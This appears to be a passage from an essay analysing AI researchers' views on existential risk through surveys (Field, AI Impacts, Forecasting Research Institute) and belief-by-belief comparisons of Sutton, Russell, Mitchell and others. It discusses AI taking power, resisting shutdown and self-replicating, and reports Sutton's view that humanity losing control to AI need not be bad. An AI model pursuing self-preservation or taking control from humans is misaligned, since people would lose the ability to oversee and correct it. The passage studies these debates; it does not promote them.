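A missing signature is only weak evidence that a researcher dismisses the risk of extinction. Suppose that 500 of 1,000 researchers take the risk seriously and 500 don't, and that 30% of the first group and 2% of the second sign a letter. The letter then has 160 signatures, and 150 of them (94%) come from people who take the risk seriously. But so do 350 of the 840 people who didn't sign (42%). In this example, a signature raises the probability that a researcher takes the risk seriously from 50% to 94%, while a missing one lowers it only to 42%.

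We can infer more when a very prominent researcher doesn't sign, because such a person has almost certainly heard of the letter. If 80% of the worried researchers had signed, only 17% of those who didn't sign would be worried. Sutton had probably heard of the extinction statement. Andrew Barto, his textbook co-author, signed it, and so did David Silver, who led the work on AlphaGo. The Center for AI Safety could list both Russell and Norvig, who wrote the standard AI textbook, but for the reinforcement learning textbook it could list only "an author". Barto and Sutton had worked on the same ideas for decades, so their technical background can't explain why only Barto signed. Readers couldn't learn from the list that Sutton also expects people to lose control of the future.

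## Surveys and forecasting studies of AI researchers

Unlike an open letter, a survey can measure each belief separately. Field surveyed AI experts in 2025 to find out how many of them worry about existential risk and why they disagree about it.

### Nine statements about AI

Field invited 1,090 people who had worked or published in machine learning, most of them NeurIPS authors, and 111 took part. The survey defined AGI as AI that is better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists.

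Field used the language model Claude to extract objections from transcripts of 42 interviews in which AI experts had responded to the standard arguments for existential risk. The nine most common objections became the statements, which people rated from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The table gives shortened versions of the statements and each group's average rating.

| Statement | Share who agreed | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
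|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 42% | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
| Some AIs may deserve moral concern | 57% | 4.29 | 3.29 | 3.21 |
| Existing methods can produce AGI | 27% | 3.57 | 2.40 | 2.29 |
| Future AIs will be tools without their own goals | 37% | 2.57 | 3.09 | 3.50 |
| Catastrophic risks are overstated | 43% | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| We can always turn AIs off if they behave badly | 35% | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
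| Advanced AIs will develop drives for self-preservation and control | 51% | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |
| Safety work often slows progress and wastes time | 17% | 2.14 | 2.29 | 1.86 |
| Technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 77% | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |

People who expected AIs to be tools without goals also tended to say that catastrophic risks are overstated and that an AI can always be turned off. Field calls this the view of AI as a controllable tool. People with the opposite view, of AI as an uncontrollable agent, expected that AIs will want to preserve themselves and were concerned about catastrophe. Those with the tool view usually wanted AGI sooner and knew less about safety research.

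The groups differed most over whether the risks are overstated and whether the off switch will work. They differed much less over self-preservation (safety researchers averaged 3.71 and academics 3.35), although that belief is central to the agent view. Some academics may therefore expect AI to resist shutdown but trust people to manage it anyway.

### Seven or eight safety researchers

The sample probably included seven or eight safety researchers, although the published share of 9.3% would be about ten of the 111 people surveyed. The published shares of all the professional groups fit a total of 86 people, eight of them in safety. The safety researchers' nine averages are all multiples of one-seventh (1.57, for example, is 11/7), as they would be with seven people. In a group of seven, one person changing an answer from 1 to 5 would raise the average by 0.57.

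Most of the safety researchers surveyed came from a fellowship programme in Cambridge that also funded Field's work, so they may think more alike than safety researchers in general. The gap between their 1.57 and the academics' 3.27 is too large to be due to chance, but it is unsurprising, because few people choose a career preventing a danger they think is exaggerated.

### Whether sceptics just haven't read the arguments

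Field suggests that scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity with safety research than from disagreement with it. The main evidence is a correlation of −0.23 between knowing the term "instrumental convergence" and agreeing that catastrophic risks are overstated. Squaring the correlation shows that the two measures share about 5% of their variation. If both follow a bell curve, a respondent who is more familiar than average with the term has a 57% chance of agreeing less than average that the risks are overstated, compared with 50% if the two were unrelated.

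Some of the more striking contrasts are based on only a few people. Of those who knew the term "scalable oversight" (ways to supervise AI that is more capable than its supervisors), 15% said people can always turn AI off, compared with 41% of the rest. But only 23% of the sample knew the term that well, so the 15% is three or four people.

The abstract also makes experts look less informed than they were. It states that only 21% had heard of instrumental convergence, but 21% is the share who knew it well or fairly well. In the paper's table, 63% had never heard of it or had only heard of it, so the other 37% knew at least a little.

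Even a strong correlation wouldn't show that reading about safety makes people worry, because worried people have more reason to read about it. Field also ran an experiment in which each participant read one of four short texts, including an excerpt from Russell's *Of myths and moonshine* and a Wired article that didn't mention existential risk, and then rated the statements again. Readers found Russell's text the most convincing, but no text changed their opinions by a statistically significant amount. A few minutes of reading is a weak test, and only 87 people reached this part. Still, the result doesn't support the idea that sceptics would change their minds if they knew the arguments.

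### An axis or two camps

Field concludes that experts "cluster into two viewpoints". But the analysis shows which statements go together, not whether experts fall into two groups. Height and weight also go together, yet most people are somewhere in the middle rather than either tall and heavy or short and light. To establish that there are two camps, Field would have to show that few experts are in the middle.

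Quite a lot of respondents seem to hold beliefs from both the tool view and the agent view. In the published figures, 43% agreed that catastrophic risks are overstated, which is part of the tool view, and 77% agreed that researchers should be concerned about those risks, which is part of the agent view. These figures add up to 120%, so at least 20% of respondents must have agreed with both. The two beliefs are compatible, since people can exaggerate a risk that is still serious.

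Responses to the statement about tools without goals give similar evidence. They averaged 3.06, with a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of 1.07, and 37% of respondents agreed with the statement. These figures are possible together only if at least about a fifth of respondents chose the neutral answer.

Some opinions don't fit either view. One respondent said the top misconception about catastrophic risk is that it comes from rogue AI rather than from harms to society that accumulate slowly. Someone with that opinion could think of AI purely as a tool and still be very worried.

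Views on the moral standing of AI may form a second axis. Most respondents (57%) agreed that some present or future AIs may deserve moral concern, and 21% disagreed, but their answers barely correlated with their other beliefs. Whether an expert fears AI is therefore a poor predictor of whether they think people might owe it anything. Sutton's suggestion that people treat some AI systems like citizens would belong on this axis. One statement isn't enough to establish an axis, though, so a better survey would include several questions about moral standing and check whether the answers correlate.

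### The AI Impacts surveys

Field didn't ask for probabilities. The best-known source of those is AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley that has surveyed authors at leading AI conferences since 2016. In October 2023, 2,778 researchers took part, in what was then the largest survey of its kind. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, first published the results in 2024:

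- The median researcher gave a 5% chance that AI better than people at everything would have "extremely bad" effects in the long run, such as human extinction. The average was 9%, and 38% of researchers gave at least 10%.
- Good outcomes seemed likelier than bad ones to 68% of researchers, but nearly half of these optimists still gave at least 5% to an extremely bad one.
- Russell's argument that advanced AI will deliver what people ask for instead of what they want struck 54% as a very important problem or among the most important in the field. They didn't generally think it more valuable to work on than other problems at the time.
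- Society should give AI safety research more priority, according to 70%, up from 49% in 2016.

These answers are more than three years old, and they were rough even in 2023. Researchers expected a 50% chance that machines could do every *task* better and more cheaply than people by 2047, but they didn't expect the same chance for every *occupation* until 2116. An occupation is made of tasks, so most of that 69-year difference probably comes from how the survey asked the question.

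To test whether wording affected answers about extinction, Grace and colleagues randomly gave each person one of three versions of the question. The median estimates were 5%, 10% and 5%. The simplest version had a median of 5% but a mean of 16.2%, because a minority gave very high estimates.

### Mitchell's objection

The 2022 survey led to a much-repeated claim that half of AI researchers see at least a 10% chance that humans will go extinct because they can't control AI. According to a column in the magazine Communications of the ACM, Melanie Mitchell found that only 162 people had answered that question, so "half of AI researchers" referred to 81 people. The column gives the total number of respondents as 4,271, but Grace and colleagues put it at 738. The larger figure seems to be the number of people invited.

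Mitchell was right that the claim did not show how few people it was based on, but the small number is less of a problem than it looks. AI Impacts' *FAQ* (2025) explains that the surveys show most questions to a random subset of participants to cover more topics. In 2023, an average of 96% of those who saw a question answered it. A random sample of 162 has a margin of error of about 8 percentage points, so the figure for all respondents was probably between 42% and 58%. In the 2023 survey, 661 people answered the same question, and 51% of them gave a probability of at least 10%.

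The popular claim has two bigger faults. It mentions only extinction, although the question covered "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". It also applies the answers to AI researchers in general, although more than four in five of those invited did not respond.

AI Impacts tried to keep people worried about AI from dominating the results. In 2023 it wrote individually to about 20,000 researchers, described the topic only as the future of AI progress, and paid participants. About 15% responded. Those who had thought little about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines gave the same median probability of extinction or disempowerment as everyone else, 5%, so AI safety enthusiasts can't have produced that figure.

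This is a good answer to the charge of bias, but it raises a different doubt, because many people gave 5% without much thought. Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher who took part and later regretted it, complained in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* that the survey didn't specify how extinction would happen. Katja Grace, who leads the surveys, replied that it is important to know whether most researchers consider existential risk a concern. The survey shows that many of them don't dismiss it, but it can't show that the risk is close to 5%.

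Results can depend heavily on who answers. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) asked the audience of an event at Harvard almost the same question. Their median answer before the event was around 50%, ten times the researchers' figure. The audience had chosen to attend a discussion of the subject, and AI had advanced a good deal since the researchers were surveyed.

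### Newer surveys of researchers

AI Impacts surveyed researchers again in 2024 but still described the results as "coming soon" in October 2025. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (November 2026) still used the 2023 answers to represent human experts when it put the same question to 241 language models. The models learned from what people have written about the subject, so their 10% is not an independent estimate.

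The largest recent survey comes from University College London, whose team announced it in *Visions, values, voices* (2025). Tech Brew's *AI researchers are split on how AI will impact society* (2025) reports that 4,260 people responded in summer 2024, before the first reasoning models. When asked "What one thing most worries you about AI?", only 3% named existential risk, according to Intelligibberish's *Only 3% of AI Researchers Worry About the Apocalypse* (2026).

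Ananya Karanam of the UCL team drew a similar conclusion to that headline in an article on whether AI researchers are concerned about the existential threat, answering in the title that "our survey suggests not". But the survey question can't show this, because respondents could name only one worry. A researcher who puts the chance of extinction at 10% could easily name misinformation, which is already happening. The UCL result is therefore compatible with the 2023 AI Impacts survey, in which 86% thought that false information such as deepfakes deserved substantial or extreme concern, and between 38% and 51%, depending on the wording, gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as extinction.

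AI Impacts also points out that only 4% of the people UCL contacted responded. AI Impacts has an interest in the comparison, but a response rate that low could heavily bias the results.

In MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, experts judged that the most severe harms of the next five years would probably come from dangerous capabilities, competition between developers, weapons and cyberattacks, concentrated power, and false information. Several of these could contribute to an existential catastrophe, but the ranking leaves out anything more than five years away.

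The large surveys of researchers all predate the attack on Hugging Face and Coxon's resignation, so they can't show whether either event changed opinion in the field.

### Eight weeks of argument

Surveys record disagreement, but respondents rarely get to argue with each other. In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict the future, arranged for people who disagreed about AI risk to debate it. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) describes the result.

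The study's participants were 11 people concerned about AI and 11 sceptics. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters, people with an outstanding record in forecasting tournaments, and the other two were experts in relevant fields. The concerned group consisted of AI safety researchers and generalists who knew a lot about AI. Open Philanthropy, the foundation that paid for the study, recommended many of them.

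For eight weeks the participants read background material, debated online and held video calls in which they had to summarize each other's views. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on this and the median concerned participant 31. They estimated the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, both at the start and at the end:

| | Median before | Median after | Range before | Range after |
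|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concerned | 25% | 20% | 4% to 65% | 2.4% to 55% |
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.0000001% to 3% | 0.0001% to 2% |

The sceptics had little to do with the small change in the concerned group's estimates. Six members of the concerned group lowered their estimates, and three of those six said they did so because governments and the public were taking AI more seriously after the release of GPT-4. Misunderstanding is a poor explanation for the remaining gap between the groups, because each could summarize the other's arguments well.

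The study defines existential catastrophe much more narrowly than usual. It requires extinction, or a collapse in which the population stays below one million or the world economy stays below $1 trillion a year for at least a million years. AI could permanently take power from a healthy population of billions without meeting this definition. One concerned participant lowered their estimate partly because they had come to think such a takeover was more likely than a catastrophe, so a lower estimate didn't always mean less worry about losing control.

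### What would have changed their minds

Participants also searched for "cruxes", questions whose answers would be known by 2030 and would shift people's estimates. Of about 250 ideas, the one that most narrowed the gap between the two groups' estimates was whether METR or a similar organization would find that leading AI models could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being switched off outside the laboratory.

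In the study's example, a sceptic ("Blake") put the risk at 0.2% and a concerned participant ("Yael") put it at 22.9%. If METR found these abilities, Blake's estimate would rise to 0.22% and Yael's to 30.5%, so they would disagree more. If METR didn't find them by 2030, Blake's estimate would hardly change and Yael's would fall to 19.4%. Both thought METR was more likely not to find them, so on average they could expect the result to reduce their disagreement by about one percentage point, or roughly 5%.

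The attack on Hugging Face was the kind of real-world demonstration that might change sceptics' minds, but it doesn't settle this question, which requires all three abilities.

Other possible events would have moved only one side. If experts chosen by the concerned group agreed on a theoretical solution to alignment, the median concerned participant's estimate would drop from 25% to 2%. If three of five named alignment researchers halved their own estimates, it would drop to 6%. The median sceptic's estimate wouldn't change in either case. For each group, the most informative question that would be answered by 2030 was whether people like themselves would change their minds.

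This could mean that people follow their friends. Rosenberg and colleagues think it more likely that participants trusted those people's reasoning and, if those people changed their minds, would take it as a sign of surprising new evidence. In either case, an outsider's argument would have little effect.

### Where the two groups agreed

Both groups thought powerful AI was likely, but they disagreed about what would follow. The median sceptic gave a 90% chance that AI would outperform people in more than 95% of economically important fields by 2100, slightly more than the concerned group's 88%. Sceptics expected that some important tasks would still need people, that robots would lag behind, and that society would respond to early dangers. Many of them assumed that the world usually changes slowly. The concerned group thought of the many large mammals that died out after humans arrived, a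 comparison similar to Russell's gorillas. They also had more confidence in arguments with several theoretical steps than the sceptics did.

Over a thousand years, the two groups' forecasts were much closer. These forecasts covered a wider set of bad outcomes from AI, in which humanity dies out, loses half its population or becomes very unhappy. The table gives the median probability for each period. The columns don't add up to 100% because the figures are medians.

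| When a bad outcome first happens | Concerned | Sceptics |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 3% | 12% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 1% | 20% |
| Never in this period | 60% | 70% |

A large part of the dispute was therefore about when these things would happen. Forecasts for the year 3000 deserve very little trust, as many participants said, but they show that these sceptics weren't confident that AI would turn out well. Several of them considered even a 1% risk high. One wrote that policy should be the same for a 1% chance of losing 60% of humanity as for a 25% chance. Someone with that view accepts the fourth claim about existential risk, that people should act now, even if they think the catastrophe is very unlikely.

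### Timelines in June 2026

The Forecasting Research Institute now surveys a panel of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public every month. Its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) covers answers from April and May 2026 and defines AGI as a commercial system that can do at least 90% of the useful tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation better than a professional at the 90th percentile, for no more than five times the cost of human labour.

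The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Assuming that happens, the median expert gave a 50% chance of it happening by 2050 and 25% by 2039. The overall chance of AGI is therefore roughly 40% by 2050 and 20% by 2039. Superforecasters also gave 80%, with a slightly earlier median date of 2047.

People answering the question have to predict what the panel will agree on, which is easy to confuse with their own opinion of whether AGI will exist. The Forecasting Research Institute had to revise its first report on the panel because of an error involving a question of this kind.

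The panel also rated how important AI would be by 2040 on a ten-point scale, where 8 means a technology like electricity and 10 means an event like the rise of humans. Between summer 2025 and spring 2026, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89.

Superforecasters and experts have often expected progress to be slower than it was. In 2022, superforecasters predicted that AI would first win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035, and experts predicted 2030. AI reached that standard in 2025. In spring 2026, the experts predicted that by the end of the year the best model would have an 80% success rate on software tasks that take a person 3.4 hours. Before the survey closed, METR reported that an Anthropic model had reached 3.1 hours.

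Superforecasters expected AGI earlier than experts did, but they were also more likely to think AI would have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years. Nearly 70% of superforecasters thought so, compared with 57.5% of experts and 42% of the public. This fits the 2023 study, in which differing expectations about when powerful AI would arrive explained little of the disagreement about risk.

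### Whether replacement would be bad

Like Field's survey, the other studies don't ask whether it would be bad for AI to replace humanity. The AI Impacts survey's scale gives human extinction as an example of an "extremely bad" outcome, so respondents don't judge that for themselves. Its closest question is how much concern people should have about AI with the wrong goals becoming powerful and reducing the role of humans in decisions. But "wrong goals" excludes a successor whose goals are good, and Grace and colleagues acknowledge that people may rate a scenario as concerning because it is likely, because it is terrible, or both.

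This makes the answers of someone like Sutton hard to interpret. He might give a very high probability to the "permanent and severe disempowerment" of humans and a low one to "extremely bad" outcomes, which would place him among the most alarmed researchers in the survey on the first question and among the optimists on the second.

The 2023 forecasting study asked when AI would have "displaced humans as the primary force that determines what happens in the future". This is very close to succession. The median answer was 2045 among concerned participants and 2450 among sceptics, and three of the 11 sceptics said never. Rosenberg and colleagues note that not everyone would see this as a bad outcome, but they didn't ask each participant for their view. We therefore don't know whether the people who expect AI to take over soon are also those who most want to prevent it.

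## The positions compared belief by belief

The researchers' own statements are better evidence than surveys, which show little about who would mind if AI replaced humanity. The table gives the positions of Sutton, Schmidhuber, Russell, Mitchell and Jordan on six beliefs, with the year of a statement that supports each position. A dash means no clear statement.

| Belief | Sutton | Schmidhuber | Russell | Mitchell | Jordan |
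|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language models lead to general intelligence | No (2025) | Not by themselves (2025) | Probably not (2026) | Doubtful (2026) | – |
| Superintelligence is likely within decades | Yes (2025) | Yes (2024) | Possible (2026) | No (2023) | No (2026) |
| It will have goals of its own | Yes (2025) | Yes (2024) | Language models may already (2023) | Language models have none (2026) | – |
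| Humans can keep control | No (2025) | Not fully (2023) | Not with today's methods (2026) | Yes (2023) | – |
| Losing control would be bad | Not necessarily (2025) | Not necessarily (2017) | Yes (2026) | Yes (2026) | – |
| Governments should restrict development now | No (2026) | A pause is impossible (2023) | Yes (2026) | Only fully autonomous agents (2025) | – |

Some of these answers simplify the statements behind them. Sutton's "yes" on superintelligence combines two forecasts. In March 2025, in BetaKit's *New Turing Award winner Richard Sutton calls doomers “out of line”*, he gave even odds of human-like AI by 2040. Three months later, he told an audience in Singapore that superintelligent agents would take several decades, according to NUS's *Experience beats knowledge* (2025). In undated slides hosted by the Future of Life Institute, he also gives a 50% chance of human-level AI by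 2040, but adds a 10% chance that nobody ever creates it, which is hard to reconcile with calling succession inevitable.

Sutton has also wavered on whether succession would be good. In Singapore he called the result of AI development an "unalloyed good", but in September he told Patel that the outcome could be bad as well as good. The table uses the later, more careful statement.

Schmidhuber's answer about control depends on the time frame. In his 2024 talk, he said the near future would centre on humans but that in the long run they "won't be able to follow". He also linked the second belief to the third, arguing that AIs without the freedom to set their own goals will never be as smart as AIs with it.

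Mitchell's statement about goals concerns existing language models, not superintelligence. Her yes on losing control is based on her agreement with Weizenbaum that people may hand too many decisions to programs. This is a much more ordinary loss of control than the one Russell fears. On the last belief, she has endorsed the view that nobody should build fully autonomous agents, but that isn't quite a demand for a law.

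Jordan's column is almost empty because he rejects the subject. He calls superintelligence a science-fiction term, so he has little reason to discuss what it would want. He told Cerf that companies' calls for regulation are "theater", but this is a judgment of the companies and doesn't show what he thinks governments should do.

### What doubt about language models predicts

Sutton, Schmidhuber, Russell and Mitchell all doubt that language models lead to general intelligence. This shared doubt can't explain why some of them are more worried about existential risk than others.

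The belief that existing methods can produce AGI may predict worry better in the field as a whole than among these four. In Field's survey, safety researchers were the most worried group and also the most inclined to hold that belief, although there were only seven or eight of them. The connection makes sense for people who expect dangerous AI to be a language model, because they would have less to worry about if language models stopped improving. Sutton, Schmidhuber and Russell all expect the most powerful AI to need more than a language model.

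Sutton and Mitchell, who both doubt language models, share one worry about the present. Sutton told BetaKit that people should be afraid of others believing what chatbots tell them, since chatbots make mistakes, and Mitchell has the same fear. But Sutton called it "a problem with people being gullible" rather than with the technology, and he most fears that AI will become a scapegoat for the world's problems.

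Sutton and Mitchell differ more over how complicated intelligence is. Both cite Moravec's observation that reasoning is easy for computers and movement is hard. Mitchell thinks it shows that people underestimate how hard human-level AI is, while Sutton sees it as a reason to start with animal intelligence. He told Patel that language is "a small veneer" and that anyone who understood a squirrel would be almost all the way to understanding human intelligence.

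Sutton explained how a machine might learn like this in a lecture at MIT, covered in The Tech's *Richard Sutton talks vision for superintelligence in Dertouzos Lecture on May 13* (2026). He showed a video of a baby going from toy to toy. His proposed design, called OaK, short for "options and knowledge", would explore in a similar way:

1. The agent notices some feature of its world, such as a sound that a toy makes.
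2. It sets itself the problem of making that happen again.
3. It learns a way of behaving that solves the problem, which Sutton calls an option.
4. It learns what the option leads to and adds this to its model of the world, which it can use for planning.

Sutton thought the core of such a mind might fit into about five pages of code. He admitted that he had no large-scale example, because nobody has yet made networks learn continually without failing. Mitchell suspects that human intelligence can't be separated from emotions, a sense of self and social life, which could not be written in five pages of code. This difference explains their forecasts much better than their shared doubt about language models. It doesn't explain who is worried, since Russell and Sutton both take superintelligence seriously but differ on whether to worry about it.

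### Whether Sutton and Russell differ only in values

Sutton and Russell seem to agree about what will happen but disagree about whether it is bad. Both think that greater intelligence brings power and that competition drives AI development. Russell finds the prospect terrible, while Sutton thinks people should be proud of it.

But Russell's forecast is conditional. He expects people to lose control if companies build AGI before anyone knows how to make it safe, and he thinks a different design and firm governments could prevent this. Sutton's four-step argument includes no such condition and no way to prevent the loss of control.

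Sutton and Russell also expect different things to happen to people. When Sequoia Capital suggested to Sutton in 2026 that humans would become irrelevant if his company succeeded, he answered, "I don't think that's true at all." He expected the world to become more exciting for them. Russell regards AGI as an existential threat. The disasters he describes in *We could coexist with superintelligent AI. But we don’t understand the risks* (2025) stop short of extinction, but they include an attack on financial markets that causes a global recession, the collapse of communication systems, a war that starts because AI has influenced people's opinions, and a small engineered pandemic.

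Sutton and Russell also disagree about how to get good behaviour from machines. Russell wants to change the machine's objective. Sutton said in Singapore that "instead of changing the AI, we ought to change the world" it operates in, so that it naturally cooperates. The disagreement is partly factual, since it depends on whether a machine much more powerful than people would still gain anything by cooperating with them.

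They would probably still disagree about values even if they settled all this. If AI took over and people lived comfortably under it, Sutton would celebrate, but Russell's comparison with gorillas implies that people would still have lost something important, the ability to decide their own future. Russell would consider human extinction the worst possible outcome, whereas Sutton has repeatedly asked why it should matter so much.

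### Superintelligence and regulation

How confident the four researchers are that superintelligence will come doesn't reliably predict whether they want governments to restrict AI. Sutton and Schmidhuber are the most confident, yet Sutton opposes restrictions and Schmidhuber thinks a pause can't work. Russell is less sure about when it will come but wants strict rules. Mitchell doubts it will come soon enough to plan for, but would still rule out fully autonomous agents.

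Positions on the fifth belief match positions on the sixth better. Russell and Mitchell think that losing control would be bad and want at least some limits. Sutton and Schmidhuber aren't convinced that it would be bad, and neither supports limits. But four people are far too few to establish a pattern. If two of the four were picked at random for each belief, the same two would be picked both times in one case out of six. Schmidhuber also gives a practical reason for rejecting a pause, so he might still reject one even if he came to think that losing control would be bad.

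A person can take part in a race and still want governments to stop it. Russell says the chief executive of an AI company, whom he doesn't name, told him that no company could pull out of the arms race alone and that only government regulation could end it. The executive didn't expect such regulation without a disaster on the scale of Chernobyl.

Russell, Sutton and Mitchell can't be ranked by how worried they are in a way that fits their views on both superintelligence and restrictions. Russell, the most worried, believes in superintelligence and supports restrictions. Sutton shares only the first view, and Mitchell only the second. Ranking Sutton second would put the one person who doesn't support restrictions between two who do, and ranking Mitchell second would put the one person who doesn't believe in superintelligence between two who do.

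These three can be placed on a different line, with Mitchell at one end, Russell in the middle and Sutton at the other end. Russell takes superintelligence seriously, as Sutton does, and wants limits, as Mitchell does. The line doesn't run from worried to unworried, because Russell is the most worried of the three.

Even this line fails once it has to include people who doubt superintelligence and also see no need for drastic action. Morris (2026), in *VET*, gives the example of Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton who argued in a 2025 essay that AI is a "normal technology" and will take decades to spread, as electricity did. They doubt that superintelligence is a realistic goal, and Morris takes their view to imply that governments have no urgent need for drastic measures. With them included, all four combinations of the two beliefs have a supporter. A line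 along which each belief changes only once can hold at most three combinations, so no such line can include all these people.

### Equal forecasts and unequal risk

Two people can make the same forecast about AI and still estimate the risk very differently, as an example with invented numbers shows. Anna and Ben both give superintelligence a 0.9 chance of arriving and, if it arrives, a 0.9 chance of taking power, so both put the probability that it takes power at 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. Anna thinks there is a 0.9 chance that this would be a catastrophe, while Ben puts the chance at 0.2. Anna's estimate of the risk is therefore 0.81 × 0.9 ≈ 0.73, and Ben's is 0.81 × 0.2 ≈ 0.16.

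Clara also puts the risk at 0.16, but for different reasons. She thinks superintelligence has only a 0.3 chance of arriving and, if it does, a 0.6 chance of taking power. She agrees with Anna that the result would probably be a catastrophe. The last column of the table shows what each person's estimate would be if they became certain that superintelligence was coming and changed none of their other beliefs.

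| Invented person | Superintelligence comes | It takes power | That is a catastrophe | Risk | Risk if superintelligence is certain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.73 | 0.81 |
| Ben | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.16 | 0.18 |
| Clara | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.16 | 0.54 |

Ben and Clara would look alike in a survey of final risk estimates alone, but a few dramatic advances in AI would more than triple Clara's estimate and hardly change Ben's. Neither Sutton nor Mitchell has given such numbers, but Sutton is more like Ben, and Mitchell is more like Clara. News of progress should therefore change Mitchell's view of the danger much more than Sutton's, provided she accepts it as progress towards superintelligence.

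Ben's 0.2 could also mean two different things. He may think that AI would probably treat people well, which is roughly Schmidhuber's hope. Or he may expect people to disappear and not consider that a catastrophe, as Sutton invited his audience to do in 2015. Evidence that powerful AI systems harm people would worry Ben in the first case but make little difference to him in the second. Any risk estimate that multiplies probabilities in this way has the same weakness, because the last number mixes a prediction with a moral judgment.

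### Morris's three dimensions

Meredith Ringel Morris, a computer scientist at the University of Washington, also found that a single scale was not enough. Her paper, published in June 2026, rates public accounts of AI on three dimensions:

- *Valence* is how good or bad the account makes AI look.
- *Effectiveness* is how capable and reliable it takes AI to be.
- *Trajectory* is how fast it expects AI to improve, spread and change society.

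Morris uses these to describe four common stories in the American media. She combines effectiveness and trajectory in her diagram because they usually go together:

| | Weaker or slower AI | Powerful, fast-moving AI |
|---|---|---|
| Positive view | Normalcy | Hype |
| Negative view | Denial | Doom |

She keeps three dimensions because "Normalcy" is an exception. On this view, AI is moderately effective and fairly neutral in value, but its effects will arrive slowly.

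Hype and Doom are related in the same way as Ben and Anna. Very powerful AI arrives soon in both stories, but this is wonderful in Hype and terrible in Doom. Morris thus reached much the same result by studying the media rather than multiplying probabilities.

But Sutton is hard to place in Morris's scheme. He said in Singapore that the world would one day see language models as a "momentary fixation". Morris puts Gary Marcus under Denial largely because he thinks the present approach will never succeed, and Sutton agrees with him about that. But Sutton's view of AI is extremely positive, so judging him by his opinion of today's systems would put him under Normalcy, next to people who compare AI with electricity, which is absurd for someone who considers AI one of the four great stages of the universe. Judging him by the machines he expects in a few decades would put him under Hype, but in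 the Hype story AI gives everyone on Earth a better life, and Sutton's enthusiasm doesn't depend on that.

The main difficulty with Morris's scheme is that valence combines AI's expected effects, people's politics and any motives they attribute to the AI itself. Sutton and Schmidhuber might score about the same on valence, although only Schmidhuber relies on AIs leaving people alone. The scheme also has no separate place for views on regulation. Marcus has spent years asking governments to regulate AI, but he shares the Denial box with people who reject the technology almost entirely.

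A single valence score also can't describe someone who thinks AI could turn out either extremely well or extremely badly. Morris lists essays by Altman and Amodei under Hype, and both men signed the 2023 statement on extinction that she discusses under Doom. They aren't necessarily contradicting themselves, since a person can think that AI will probably be wonderful but might kill everyone. Averaging the two views would make them look lukewarm. Morris designed the scheme, however, to help the public judge stories about AI, not to classify researchers.

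### Brooks, Bengio and Irving

The five researchers in the first table suggested its six beliefs, so trying it on other researchers is a better test. Rodney Brooks, a roboticist at MIT, is one of Morris's examples of Normalcy. She cites a 2017 essay in which he argued that people exaggerate what a technology will do in the short term but fail to foresee how people will use it decades later.

That essay places Brooks near Mitchell on the speed of progress, but it doesn't settle where he stands on the last two beliefs. His point about unforeseen uses could even support caution. Morris objects to Normalcy in general because AI has recently advanced much faster in mathematics and in finding security flaws than Normalcy predicts. This doesn't refute Brooks's point about adoption, since proving a theorem is different from changing how hospitals or factories work.

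Bengio is harder to place on a single line from worried to unworried because one of his beliefs has changed without the others. In January 2026 he told Fortune (2026) that his optimism had risen "by a big margin" over the past year because his research pointed to a technical solution to AI's biggest safety risks. He had become more confident that humans can keep control, which should have moved him along that line, away from the people who want restrictions. Yet in October he still supported the scientists' letter calling for global rules on containing AI.

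He had good reason not to. He discussed his design, Scientist AI, on a podcast in April, and 80,000 Hours (2026) summarizes the objections to it. Critics say that it may be less technically solid in practice than it sounds, and that it may arrive too late to matter because the most advanced systems are improving so fast and cost so much to match. So "humans can keep control" combines two beliefs, that a method exists and that companies will use it in time. Someone who accepts the first but doubts the second has a strong reason to want regulation.

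Geoffrey Irving, chief scientist of the research organization Resolution, has much shorter timelines than Sutton. In a June 2026 interview, Reed (2026) reports that Irving thinks superintelligence could arrive within two to three years. Irving also thinks AI companies' plans for alignment might work, though he sees no compelling evidence that they will keep working beyond human-level AI. He expects superintelligence sooner than Russell does but seems more hopeful about companies' existing methods. None of the original five holds this combination of views, but the table can accommodate it.

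### The case for two sides

The best argument for the two-sided picture is practical. A government either passes a law or doesn't, and a scientist asked to sign a letter either signs or doesn't. Sutton's cheerful opposition and Schmidhuber's resignation have the same effect on whether AI is restricted, so anyone counting support for a bill can reasonably ignore the reasons behind it.

The two-sided picture may also be accurate for most researchers. These five are well known partly because their views are unusual, so they can show that exceptions exist but not how common they are. In Field's survey, people who thought of AI as a controllable tool also tended to think the risks are overstated. A line from worried to unworried would be a useful summary if it described 90 of 100 researchers correctly, even though it misplaced Sutton and Mitchell. Field's data don't establish whether the real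 figure is that high, since quite a few respondents held beliefs from both views.

The practical argument also has a limit, because each question divides people differently. On military AI, for example, Sutton is closer to Russell than on almost any other question. Russell wants a ban on algorithms that can decide to kill people, and Mitchell worries about AI in warfare. Sutton told BetaKit that he wouldn't work on military AI and that "we shouldn't be eager to make force-projecting AI". Refusing to build weapons is different from supporting a ban, though, and Sutton dislikes centralized control.

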